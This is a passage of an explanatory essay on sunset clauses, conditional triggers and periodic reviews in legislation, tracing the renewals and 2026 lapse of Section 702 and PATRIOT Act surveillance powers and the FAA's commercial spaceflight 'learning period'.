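# Sunset clauses, automatic triggers and periodic review in laws on fast-changing technology

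## What sunset clauses, triggers and review duties do

Legislators put sunset clauses, conditional triggers and periodic reviews into a law when they expect the facts behind it to change. These provisions appear in tax codes, farm programmes, and laws on surveillance, spaceflight and weapons testing. In 2026, American bills on artificial intelligence also included them.

A rule about a fast-moving technology tends to go out of date. According to *Delegation and Time* (Adler and Walker 2020), when Congress does not revisit an old statute, the agency that enforces it stretches its powers to cover problems nobody had in mind at the start, or the statute becomes obsolete, or both. When the Environmental Protection Agency took up greenhouse gases, it had only the decades-old Clean Air Act to work with, and the act was poorly suited to climate policy. But a rule that changes all the time is not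 much use either, because companies invest around a rule only if they expect it to last, and a foreign state deciding whether to match it will also consider whether it will last. James Madison complained of "continual change even of good measures" in *The Federalist*, in a passage that *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) cites on the value of stable law.

The three devices are different compromises between those two worries.

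A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The 1994 federal ban on certain assault weapons had a ten-year sunset clause, and it lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

A conditional trigger starts, stops or changes a rule when a stated event occurs. American unemployment insurance, for instance, pays extra benefits once a state's unemployment reaches a certain level.

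A periodic review is a legal duty to re-examine a law at set times, with or without an obligation to act on the result. Since 1998, the Federal Communications Commission has had to review its rules for telecommunications companies every even-numbered year to determine whether competition has made any of them unnecessary.

### What happens if the legislature does nothing

A permanent law stays in force until the legislature repeals it, while a law with a sunset clause lapses unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that the two kinds of law "differ only in their respective default rules". Neither default is final, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing its laws.

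The default frequently decides the outcome because Congress most often does nothing. Kysar cites an estimate by the political scientist Sarah Binder that about three-quarters of the significant issues before Congress now end in gridlock, compared with a postwar low of 27 percent.

Suppose the House and the president want to keep a law and a majority of the Senate wants to end it. If the law is permanent, it stays, because the House will reject any repeal bill the Senate passes. If the law has a sunset clause, the Senate can end it by declining to pass the renewal. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, but the sunset clause has shifted what Adler and Walker call "the burden of inertia" from the people who want repeal to the people who want renewal.

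The president's veto works the same way. In 1789, when the First Congress debated whether its law on import duties should have an end date, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts argued that without one, the president or a single house could block a repeal. Madison, who wanted the end date, won. Gerry's point applies most strongly to laws that give the executive a power. A president who likes the power can veto its repeal, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to take it back. With a sunset clause, the president has to persuade both chambers to renew it. This is one reason Gersen concludes that temporary laws strengthen Congress against the executive. For laws that restrain the executive, the effect is reversed. A president needs both chambers to remove a permanent restriction, but may be able to end a temporary one by vetoing its renewal.

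Sunset clauses have more mixed effects on committee chairs, who largely control which bills their committees take up. Chairs can block a bill to repeal a permanent law they favour or to renew an expiring law they dislike. But expiry dates also limit their freedom to choose what to work on. Gersen reports that in 1992 expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of committee chairs. When a nuclear liability law was due to expire, an aide on the House Interior Committee said that the committee's members were "not the masters of our own fates". In return, the chair gets a bill that has to move and a chance to rewrite its terms.

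None of this guarantees that Congress will reconsider the law sensibly. Kysar points out that the quarrels and crowded agendas that caused the gridlock may well remain when the law is due to expire. The law can then lapse even if most legislators want to keep it.

### The choices that matter in drafting

The effect of a sunset clause depends heavily on the length of the term. In Gersen's simple model, a law brings some group a benefit *v* each year, and the group values each later year at a fraction δ of the year before. A law certain to last forever is worth *v*/(1 − δ) today, and one certain to end after *k* years is worth *v*(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the permanent law is worth 10*v*, a ten-year law about 6.5*v* and a three-year law about 2.7*v*. In reality repeal and renewal are both possible, so the gap will usually be smaller, but the model explains why opponents resist a short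 law less. Once it has passed, they have little reason to seek early repeal when they can wait for it to expire. With a ten-year term, Gersen expects both sides to behave for the first few years much as if the law were permanent.

The people subject to the law make a similar calculation. They may put off an expensive change if they expect the law to lapse, or rush to collect a benefit before it does. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh 2015) treats the expectation of renewal as key to how people behave under a temporary law. This behavior makes a short law less reliable as an experiment. A costly rule can look less effective during its trial than it would be if it were permanent, and a subsidy can look more effective. As Gersen notes, the legislature may therefore end a law it should keep or renew one it should drop.

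The drafter also has to say what lapses, which can be a whole statute, one power within it, an agency, the agency's regulations or only the authority to spend money. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, thought the last of these was perhaps the most common. A lapse often brings an older law back into force, so the drafter may also need to consider what that law says. The one-year repeal of the federal estate tax was due to end after 2010, which would have brought back an older law with a much lower exemption than the one in force just before the repeal. Congress did not want that and set the exemption at $5 million instead.

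A savings clause keeps some activities lawful if they are already under way when a law lapses. The first US federal bankruptcy law, passed in 1800 for a term of about five years, let bankruptcy proceedings that had already begun run to completion after its end date, though Congress repealed the law after three years. A broad savings clause can mean that a lapse has little immediate effect.

The effect of a conditional trigger depends on who decides that the event has happened. A statistical office publishes the unemployment rate, which leaves little to dispute. The Controlled Substances Act, by contrast, sorts drugs partly by whether they have a currently accepted medical use, which officials have to judge. A law can also leave the decision to the president through a presidential finding, a formal statement that a condition named in the law now holds. Unless the law compels the president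 to issue the finding when the facts support it, a president who dislikes the consequence can decline to do so. Legislatures can also override automatic formulas. Medicare once adjusted doctors' pay automatically by a formula based on costs, enrolment and economic growth, but Congress overrode the results more often than not and repealed the formula in 2015.

The value of a periodic review depends on whether anything follows from it. Common Cause, the citizens' lobbying group that campaigned for state sunset laws, defined them in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) as requiring review of agencies "under the threat of automatic termination". McMurtry distinguishes two parts of a sunset law, an end date that forces action and a framework for evaluating past performance. He does not count Kentucky as a sunset state because its reviews came with no automatic end. The telecommunications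 review has no end date either, so a rule stays in force until the commission decides to change it, however strong the case against it.

### Laws that update themselves

Sunset clauses and reviews both leave someone to decide whether the law should change. Kysar focuses instead on "dynamic legislation", defined as laws that adjust their own rules to later circumstances without a new vote, using criteria that the legislature fixed in advance and that lie outside the law itself. Kysar classes sunset clauses as "prompting legislation" because they only press Congress to act.

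Inflation indexing is a familiar example of what Kysar calls "dynamic legislation". Before 1981, rising prices pushed American taxpayers into higher tax brackets although no one had voted to raise their taxes. Congress then tied the brackets to inflation, and they have adjusted automatically since. A law that raised top tax rates whenever the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, passed a set figure would also qualify. Kysar's definition excludes a tax cut that phases in by the calendar, because a date does not reflect changed conditions. It also excludes an agency applying a broad standard to new facts, as under the Controlled Substances Act. The term "conditional trigger" is therefore broader than "dynamic legislation", since it includes triggers that depend on an official's judgement.

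Kysar thinks Congress should use automatic triggers far more, and sketches how one might work for climate policy. Officials would report measurements such as temperature changes, sea levels and other countries' efforts to cut carbon, and the law's requirements would tighten or loosen according to an index built from them. This would leave the agency less discretion than it has now and make the policy harder for a new president to reverse.

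To write an automatic trigger, the legislature has to know at the start which measurements will matter and how the rule should respond to them. Kysar accepts this, and argues that a legislature that wants to keep control of a policy should choose dynamic legislation if it can see some way ahead, but will tend to choose a sunset clause if it knows little about the future. Lawmakers writing about a new technology are usually in the second position. They may find a number that tracks what they care about today but have no good reason to think it will still do so in five years.

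A subtler objection is that an automatic adjustment can correct most of an error and leave too little for lawmakers to bother fixing. Kysar illustrates this with tax rates. Suppose the current top rate is 25 percent, both chambers want 35, and the president wants 40. All of them gain from a bill raising it to 35, so they will probably pass one. If an automatic adjustment has already moved the rate to 34, they may not bother, and the rate stays slightly wrong. Kysar considers this a narrow problem, and for tax rates that seems right. It would be more serious where small errors are harmful, or where the measure drifts from its purpose too slowly for anyone to notice.

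### From temporary statutes to the sunset movement

Temporary laws are much older than the term "sunset clause". An English statute of 1571 against fraudulent transfers of property was temporary at first. The English law of 1705 that first let honest bankrupts clear their debts had a three-year term, which Parliament extended several times. By the 1770s, most American colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on temporary laws due for renewal.

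The American founders disagreed about how widely laws should carry end dates. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to Madison that no generation may bind the next, and that every constitution and every law therefore "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Madison replied that generations have no clear boundaries, and that each approaching end date would bring faction and instability. Alexander Hamilton defended a more modest measure, the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, because it would make legislators vote again in front of their constituents and give the opposition a regular occasion to warn the public. Early Congresses used end dates for some of their most contentious measures. The Sedition Act of 1798 lapsed in 1801, and the charters of the first two national banks also expired. Whether end dates improve deliberation is still disputed. Gersen is hopeful where uncertainty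 is high, while Kysar (2011) argued in *Lasting Legislation* that they seldom give lawmakers better information.

In the twentieth century, proposals for expiry dates came to focus on regulatory agencies. William O. Douglas, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and later a Supreme Court justice, urged President Franklin Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could capture it. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight" but never acted on the idea. The political scientist Theodore Lowi revived the proposal in *The End of Liberalism* as a "tenure-of-statutes act", which would require periodic renewal of the laws authorising agencies. Common Cause then promoted the idea under the catchier name "sunset". In *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, Lowi wrote that the group had "innocently, stole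 the idea from me". According to LegiSource's *Sunset Review*, Colorado's regulatory department says the name was coined in that state.

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. Newspaper entries in the Denver Public Library's *Western History Subject Index* show that medical and health groups united against the bill in March and Governor Richard Lamm signed it in April. *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Woodard and Howe, 1989) explains that the act put regulatory agencies on a staggered review schedule, with each ceasing to exist unless new legislation renews it. The process has since spread to other bodies. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*, a new advisory committee now starts with a term of at most ten years. By July of the year before its end date, it must report its spending, its meetings and what came of its proposals, and give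 reasons for continuing. A state office then analyses its performance before legislators decide. They may continue the committee past its first end date without setting another.

By 1982, 36 states had some version of a sunset law. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) found that most of these laws set terms of four to twelve years, with legislative staff or state auditors usually doing the review. In Congress, Senator Joseph Biden introduced the first federal sunset bill in 1975, and in 1978 the Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have put nearly every federal programme under review at least once in ten years. That bill never became law, and Congress has continued to attach end dates to individual statutes.

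## Surveillance powers with an end date: the USA PATRIOT Act and Section 702

Congress put end dates on two sets of surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had renewed them sixteen times in total by June 2026. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it easier for investigators to tap phones and demand records in terrorism and espionage cases. Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Three of the older powers lapsed in March 2020 and have not been restored. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the agencies kept collecting communications under a savings clause.

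### The PATRIOT Act, 2001 to 2020

The Bush administration did not want an end date. Nine days after the attacks, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that any emergency law should lapse after two years unless Congress re-enacted it, while a bipartisan commission studied the larger questions. Katyal (2004), in *Sunsetting Judicial Opinions*, describes how the idea entered the House bill over the objections of Attorney General John Ashcroft, who said that "No one can guarantee that terrorism will sunset in two years". Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, estimated that much of the House's support for the bill depended on the sunset clause. The administration therefore had to accept one, and the final law set the powers to expire on 31 December 2005, a little over four years after it passed.

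The clause covered sixteen provisions. A Congressional Research Service list of them includes fairly technical ones, such as seizing voicemail with a warrant and serving warrants for electronic evidence nationwide. Sections 206 and 215 proved more contentious. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target from phone to phone. Section 215 let the FBI seek a court order for "any tangible thing", where the older law had covered only a few kinds of business records. It also lowered the standard the FBI had to meet, as Liu (2021) notes in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. In 2004 Congress added a "lone wolf" power, with the same end date, for surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a foreign group.

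The law also had a savings clause. According to *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (Doyle, 2005), if the powers lapsed, investigators could still use them in foreign intelligence investigations that began before the end date, and for offences that began or occurred before it.

Congress had not agreed on a renewal by the end of 2005, so it moved the expiry date to early February 2006 and then to 10 March. That month it made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent and extended Sections 206 and 215 and the lone-wolf power until the end of 2009. The 2006 law also tightened Section 215. The FBI now had to give facts showing that the records were relevant to an investigation, senior officials had to approve requests for library or medical records, and recipients could challenge orders in court.

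The next four renewals, between December 2009 and May 2011, changed only the expiry date. During this period the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. The public learned of this only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

With the programme in the open, a routine renewal was no longer possible. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. Senate leaders still sought a plain extension, failed to get one, and let the three powers lapse on 1 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to FISA Expiring on December 15 2019* attributes the difficulty to the controversy over Section 215. One day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the powers until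 December 2019 with new limits:

- The government could no longer collect phone records in bulk. It had to name a specific person, account or device.
- Phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order to obtain those of a suspect's contacts and of the contacts' contacts.
- The surveillance court, which until then had usually heard only the government's side, had to consider appointing an outside lawyer in cases that raised new legal questions.
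- The government had to review the court's significant opinions for publication.

In late 2019 Congress postponed the powers' expiry again, to 15 March 2020. *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), a law firm's newsletter, notes that Congress had typically met calls for reform by extending the powers for short periods while it negotiated. This time, according to the digital rights group EFF, the House passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms just before the deadline, but the two chambers did not agree on a text. The Senate then passed a bill to revive the powers temporarily, but the House left for recess without taking it up (Savage, *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools*, 2020). According to Holland & Knight, the Senate passed another version with some reforms in May. President Trump threatened a veto, and the House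 dropped the bill. A Congressional Research Service overview still listed the three powers as expired in 2024.

These powers expired without Congress voting to end them, because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on the terms for renewing them.

### Section 702, from 2008 to 2024

Section 702 replaced the Protect America Act of 2007, a stopgap that lapsed in February 2008, almost five months before Congress passed the new law. Under Section 702 the agencies choose foreign targets by phone number or email address, without a separate court order for each. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target talks to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that conversation, and the FBI can later search the stored material for a particular American without a warrant.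 Critics want a judge to approve those searches first, and most of the renewal fights have been about this proposed warrant requirement.

The first renewal of Section 702, in 2012, extended its expiry date by five years and changed nothing else. The second, passed in January 2018 after a short extension, required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of searches for Americans' communications in some ordinary criminal cases.

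The third renewal followed the same course. Congress missed the end of 2023, used the annual defence bill to move the date to 19 April 2024, and then passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. An amendment to require warrants failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. The final law made 56 changes, including rules on which FBI staff must approve a search for an American's data. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, testified to Congress that the law also widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. Earlier renewals had lasted five years or more, but House Speaker Mike Johnson shortened this one to two, according to *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025).

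The table shows every renewal of both sets of powers, counting the laws of March 2006 as one.

| Renewed in | Powers | New end date | What changed besides the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | PATRIOT Act and lone wolf | 3 February 2006 | Nothing |
| February 2006 | PATRIOT Act and lone wolf | 10 March 2006 | Nothing |
| March 2006 | PATRIOT Act and lone wolf | End of 2009 for three powers | Fourteen provisions permanent, tighter rules on records |
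| December 2009 | Remaining three | 28 February 2010 | Nothing |
| February 2010 | Remaining three | 28 February 2011 | Nothing |
| February 2011 | Remaining three | 27 May 2011 | Nothing |
| May 2011 | Remaining three | 1 June 2015 | Nothing |
| June 2015 | Remaining three | 15 December 2019 | End of bulk collection, outside lawyers in court |
| November 2019 | Remaining three | 15 March 2020 | Nothing |
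| December 2012 | Section 702 | End of 2017 | Nothing |
| December 2017 | Section 702 | 19 January 2018 | Nothing |
| January 2018 | Section 702 | End of 2023 | Court order for some FBI searches |
| December 2023 | Section 702 | 19 April 2024 | Nothing |
| April 2024 | Section 702 | 20 April 2026 | 56 changes, more companies covered |
| 17 April 2026 | Section 702 | 30 April 2026 | Nothing |
| 30 April 2026 | Section 702 | 12 June 2026 | Nothing |

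Of the sixteen renewals, four changed the law and twelve only moved the expiration date. Before each of those four, Congress had failed to finish on time and had either extended the powers briefly or let them lapse. But short extensions did not always lead to reform. Those of 2010 and early 2011 led only to further extensions, and the one of November 2019 ended in a lapse.

### How the 2026 renewal failed

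In 2024 Donald Trump told Congress to "KILL FISA", but by 2026, as president, he wanted Section 702 renewed without changes. Republicans who favoured a warrant requirement resisted, and in April they helped defeat both a five-year and an 18-month extension in the House. Three days before the 20 April deadline, Congress extended Section 702 by ten days, as Kim and Ferris reported for CNN.

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). To win over some Republican opponents, Johnson had attached an unrelated ban on a government-issued digital dollar. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, had already said repeatedly that the Senate would not accept the ban, according to NPR's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). The next day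 Congress instead moved the end date to 12 June, by voice vote in the Senate and by 261 votes to 111 in the House, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

In return for the extra weeks, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and long-standing critic of the programme, secured a deal over a secret opinion that the surveillance court had written in March about the government's use of Section 702. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to press for its release within 15 days, which Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) described as a guarantee. The administration did not release the opinion. In September it also missed a statutory deadline, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026).

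In early June the Senate seemed close to a three-year deal with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, the official who oversees all the intelligence agencies. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and had no background in intelligence. Democrats objected above all to how he had used his housing post. In the House debate of 10 June, Representative Jamie Raskin said that Pulte had compiled mortgage files on three of the president's opponents and referred them for prosecution (Congressional Record, 2026). All three cases had collapsed. Even Democrats who usually sided with the intelligence agencies now refused to renew the law. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had spent what he called hundreds of hours negotiating the renewal but opposed it that evening.

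Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that Democrats were arguing about personalities, because the director of national intelligence (DNI) has no authority to search Section 702 data. His point about searches is fair, but the director and the attorney general together write the rules for choosing targets, searching the data and handling what the agencies find about Americans, and submit them to the court every year. Some Republicans were uneasy too. Thune said, "We don't need a weaponized DNI".

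Seven Senate Republicans also voted to block debate on the deal, as Bullis (2026) reported in *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*. House leaders then sought a three-week extension, until 2 July, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The House rejected the bill on 11 June by 218 votes to 198. Nineteen Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Both chambers left town that day. As EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted, Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June, for the first time since its passage in 2008.

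On 11 June Trump had also named Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, which might have solved the problem. But on 17 June he announced that he would not sign a renewal without the SAVE America Act, an unrelated bill on voter identification. Clayton's confirmation hearing, due that day, did not take place. *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats had thought they were on a "glide path" to renewal. The sunset clause had allowed every faction to bargain by withholding support for renewal, and by now much of the bargaining was about other subjects.

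### Why the collection continued

The programme continued after the lapse, although its supporters had warned in the preceding days that it would "go dark". It continued because Section 702 works through a chain of yearly approvals, and the savings clause protects existing approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) sets out the steps.

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit to the surveillance court a description of how the agencies will choose targets, search the data and protect Americans' information.
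2. The court either orders corrections or approves the plan for up to one year. This is the court certification.
3. The government sends directives to phone and internet companies, ordering them to help.
4. If Section 702 lapses, the savings clause provides that "any order, authorization, or directive" already issued stays in effect until its own expiry date.

The court had approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026, about a month before Section 702 was first due to expire. They therefore run until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The savings clause also preserves the protection against lawsuits for companies that comply.

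Crawford doubted that this would work smoothly. He told the House that a lapse meant "uncharted territory", in which companies might stop cooperating, outside groups might sue, and intelligence staff might fear personal liability for using an expired power. Roll Call reported in July that no court had tested the arrangement.

There is a close precedent, though. After the Protect America Act lapsed in 2008, Yahoo resisted a directive issued under it. The surveillance court held that the directive was still valid and that the court could enforce it. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) adds that Congress later strengthened the savings clause. The precedent is imperfect because the appeals court that upheld the Yahoo decision did not rule on whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. But Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*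 (2026) reports that advocates on all sides thought a challenge in 2026 would probably fail.

The Biden administration had made similar use of the court before the 2024 deadline. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, complained at the time that the government was using "a secret court to unilaterally extend a mass spying program". In 2026, by contrast, critics of Section 702 pointed to the court certification because it showed that Congress had time to consider reforms. Either side can therefore use the clause to argue for waiting. The clause also gives the executive some control over the real end date, since the government decides when to go to the court. A certification obtained just before a lapse lets the programme run for almost another year.

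The savings clause in the PATRIOT Act lets investigations that were already open when a power lapsed keep using it until they close, with no one-year limit. For example, the FBI could keep using Section 215 in an inquiry into a terrorist group that it had opened before 15 March 2020, while new inquiries had to rely on the narrower law from before 2001. The 2020 lapse therefore took effect gradually, as old investigations closed, whereas Section 702 collection has a fixed final date.

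### The position in December 2026

By mid-July the alarm had faded, partly because collection was continuing, according to Roll Call. It quoted one Republican who described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying* (Silverio, 2026) reports that the Senate later confirmed Clayton. That removed the objection Democrats had given in June, but Congress still did not renew the law.

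Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, now wanted a quick renewal before his own party took over. "My preference would be, let's just take the win that's on the table", he said. Demand Progress attacked his remarks in *Jim Himes Betrays Dems by Endorsing Trump's Surveillance Agenda* (2026). Himes expected "a very different 702" if the matter waited until the new year. Republican Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law.

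In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (The Intercept, 20 November), Sledge (2026) reported that Himes and Senator Mark Warner were leading the push for renewal. Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms, and said he had never felt so close to achieving them. More than 25 civil-society groups had already asked Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, where members would have little chance to debate or amend it.

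As of 18 November, negotiators from the two chambers had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and a summary published on 4 December reported no later decision. Congress passes a defence bill every year, which makes it attractive to attach other measures to it, but this one faced opposition in both chambers. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House had passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version because of the war in Iran.

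If Congress does nothing, the certifications will expire on 17 March 2027. The savings clause preserves old orders but does not authorise new ones. The agencies would then generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications they collect in the United States, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. With some 350,000 targets, they could hardly replace more than a small part of the programme that way. On 6 June, before the lapse, the chairmen of two Senate committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could leave surveillance with fewer safeguards than the lapsed law, though it might not survive in court.

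### Did the end dates force a debate?

Civil-liberties groups defend end dates because they force the government to return to Congress and justify its powers. In February 2026, Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* called the coming expiry an opportunity for oversight. The history supports this view. Congress tightened the rules in 2006, 2015, 2018 and 2024, each time in a renewal that the intelligence agencies needed. Leaders who preferred plain extensions probably would not have scheduled those votes without a deadline. The fourteen provisions that Congress made permanent in 2006 have had no comparable series of votes.

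But legislators can reach a deadline without knowing what the government is doing in secret. Congress could have stopped the bulk collection of phone records at any of the four renewals between 2009 and 2011, but it changed nothing. The debate that produced the USA FREEDOM Act depended on Snowden's leak as much as on the expiry date. In 2026, the House similarly voted on an extension although the most relevant court opinion had not been made public. A sunset clause for a secret programme needs a disclosure rule, and the missed deadlines of 2026 suggest that the rule needs a penalty for breaking it.

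Renewal can also expand a power. The 2024 law restricted FBI searches but also brought more companies into the programme. According to Raskin, Republican leaders offered a text in April 2026 that would have let the government deliberately target Americans under Section 702 for the first time. The proposal failed overnight, but members had very little time to read it.

CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) found that the two sides also disagree about what the 2024 reforms achieved. The FBI's own count of its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. An official report called the 2025 increase slight, though it was about a third. Much of the earlier fall came before the 2024 law, because the FBI had already tightened its own rules. Goitein argued that the true number may be much higher, because the bureau did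 not track all its searches. Senate Republicans, in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), cited a Justice Department finding that 98.6 percent of searches complied with the rules. But the reliability of a compliance rate depends on the record of searches behind it, and without a complete record Congress could not use the two-year trial to find out whether the reforms had worked.

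The end date has had a clearer effect on bargaining than on knowledge about the program. The lapse made inaction work against the supporters of Section 702, which helps explain both Himes's hurry in November and Wyden's optimism. The length of a renewal is also open to bargaining. Raskin told the House that Democrats might accept a ten-year renewal if it came with a warrant requirement. Even so, Section 702 has never had a general warrant requirement in eighteen years of deadlines.

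### Did the lapses leave dangerous gaps?

The security argument against end dates is that they put a valuable programme at risk for reasons unrelated to its value. The government attributes more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing to Section 702. *FISA Reauthorization* (2023), from the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee, called it one of the most effective tools for protecting the country. Crawford pointed out in June 2026 that the lapse would coincide with the World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary.

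So far, the more alarming predictions about letting these powers lapse have not come true. The 2015 lapse lasted a day. After the 2020 lapse, Congress left three powers expired for years, although the intelligence agencies had asked for permanent renewal. This suggests legislators did not think the powers were indispensable. In 2026, collection continued, and members of Congress moved on to other business within a month.

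None of these lapses was a fair test, however. In 2020 the FBI could still use the old powers in its existing investigations, which probably included many of the most important ones. In 2026 the court certification kept the whole programme running. A company may also have resisted a directive without anyone outside the secret court knowing. The public did not see the details of Yahoo's challenge until 2014, six years after the ruling.

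The security case is more convincing in a more modest form. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that accepting any risk was irresponsible when Congress could have reduced it to zero. Congress did indeed have little to gain from taking even a small risk over the choice of an acting director. But if Congress renews a programme whenever someone mentions a risk, the programme has an end date in name only. The savings clause was meant to ease that conflict by letting Congress miss a deadline without losing the intelligence at once. It worked that way in 2026, but it also removed most of the pressure to settle the dispute. Congress will face that pressure again as 17 March 2027 approaches, this time with no certification left to keep the collection going.

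## Private spaceflight and human cloning: an expiry date and a mandatory review compared

In 2004, Congress withheld a power over private spaceflight from the executive until a set date, whereas the surveillance laws granted powers until a set date. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, but barred the agency for eight years from proposing most kinds of rules to protect them. Congress has extended this "learning period" repeatedly, and it now ends on 1 January 2028.

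Australia's 2002 ban on human cloning had no expiry date, but the law required an independent review after about three years. That review led Parliament to legalise cloning for research in 2006. Legislators in both countries were regulating a technology whose risks and uses nobody yet knew well, so the two cases offer a fairly direct comparison between an expiry date and a mandatory review.

### The spaceflight learning period

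Congress passed the 2004 act the same year SpaceShipOne made the first private crewed spaceflight, and expected paying passengers to follow soon. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*, members did not want heavy regulation to stifle the new business. They preferred to wait until enough flights had shown which rules were needed, which they guessed would take eight years.

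In the meantime, passengers fly at their own risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) describes the "informed consent" system. A company must tell passengers in writing about the dangers of launch and re-entry, the safety record of its vehicle, and the fact that the US government has not certified it. Passengers also waive legal claims against the company and the government. The FAA can set basic medical and training requirements, and it can regulate the crew because their mistakes could endanger people on the ground. Beyond that, until the restriction on its powers expires, it can propose a rule only about a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so.

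| Year | Law that set the date | End date | Time added | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act | October 2012 | About 8 years | Passenger flights seemed close |
| 2012 | FAA reform law | 1 October 2015 | 3 years | Passenger flights had not begun |
| 2015 | Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act | 1 October 2023 | 8 years | Still no passenger flights, and FAA told to report on readiness |
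| 2023 | Stopgap government funding law | 1 January 2024 | 3 months | Stopgap |
| 2023–24 | Short-term aviation laws | May 2024 | About 4 months | Stopgap |
| May 2024 | FAA reauthorisation | 1 January 2025 | About 7 months | Left time to negotiate a longer extension |
| December 2024 | Annual defence law | 1 January 2028 | 3 years | Industry said it still had too little experience |

The early extensions are easy to defend because, after SpaceShipOne, no commercial mission took people to space until 2018, so the FAA had almost nothing to learn from. By 2024 companies were flying people regularly, and the argument had shifted from the number of flights to what the industry had learned from them. SpaceNews reports that companies said they had too little experience to develop the best practices that rules could be based on.

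Since 2023, every extension has been part of a bill that Congress had to pass for other reasons. One was in the law that prevented a government shutdown in autumn 2023, as SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations "Learning Period" for Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2023) noted. The May 2024 extension was one section of a 1,083-page aviation act. A member of Congress who thought the FAA should start writing rules would have had to vote against the whole bill.

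### What the flights and the crash taught

By May 2025, companies had flown 51 crewed missions under FAA licences or permits, more since 2021 than in the previous 17 years. No passenger, government astronaut or bystander had died. The only fatal accident was in 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another. The crash was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, a rate of about 2.8 percent, and there were none among the orbital flights.

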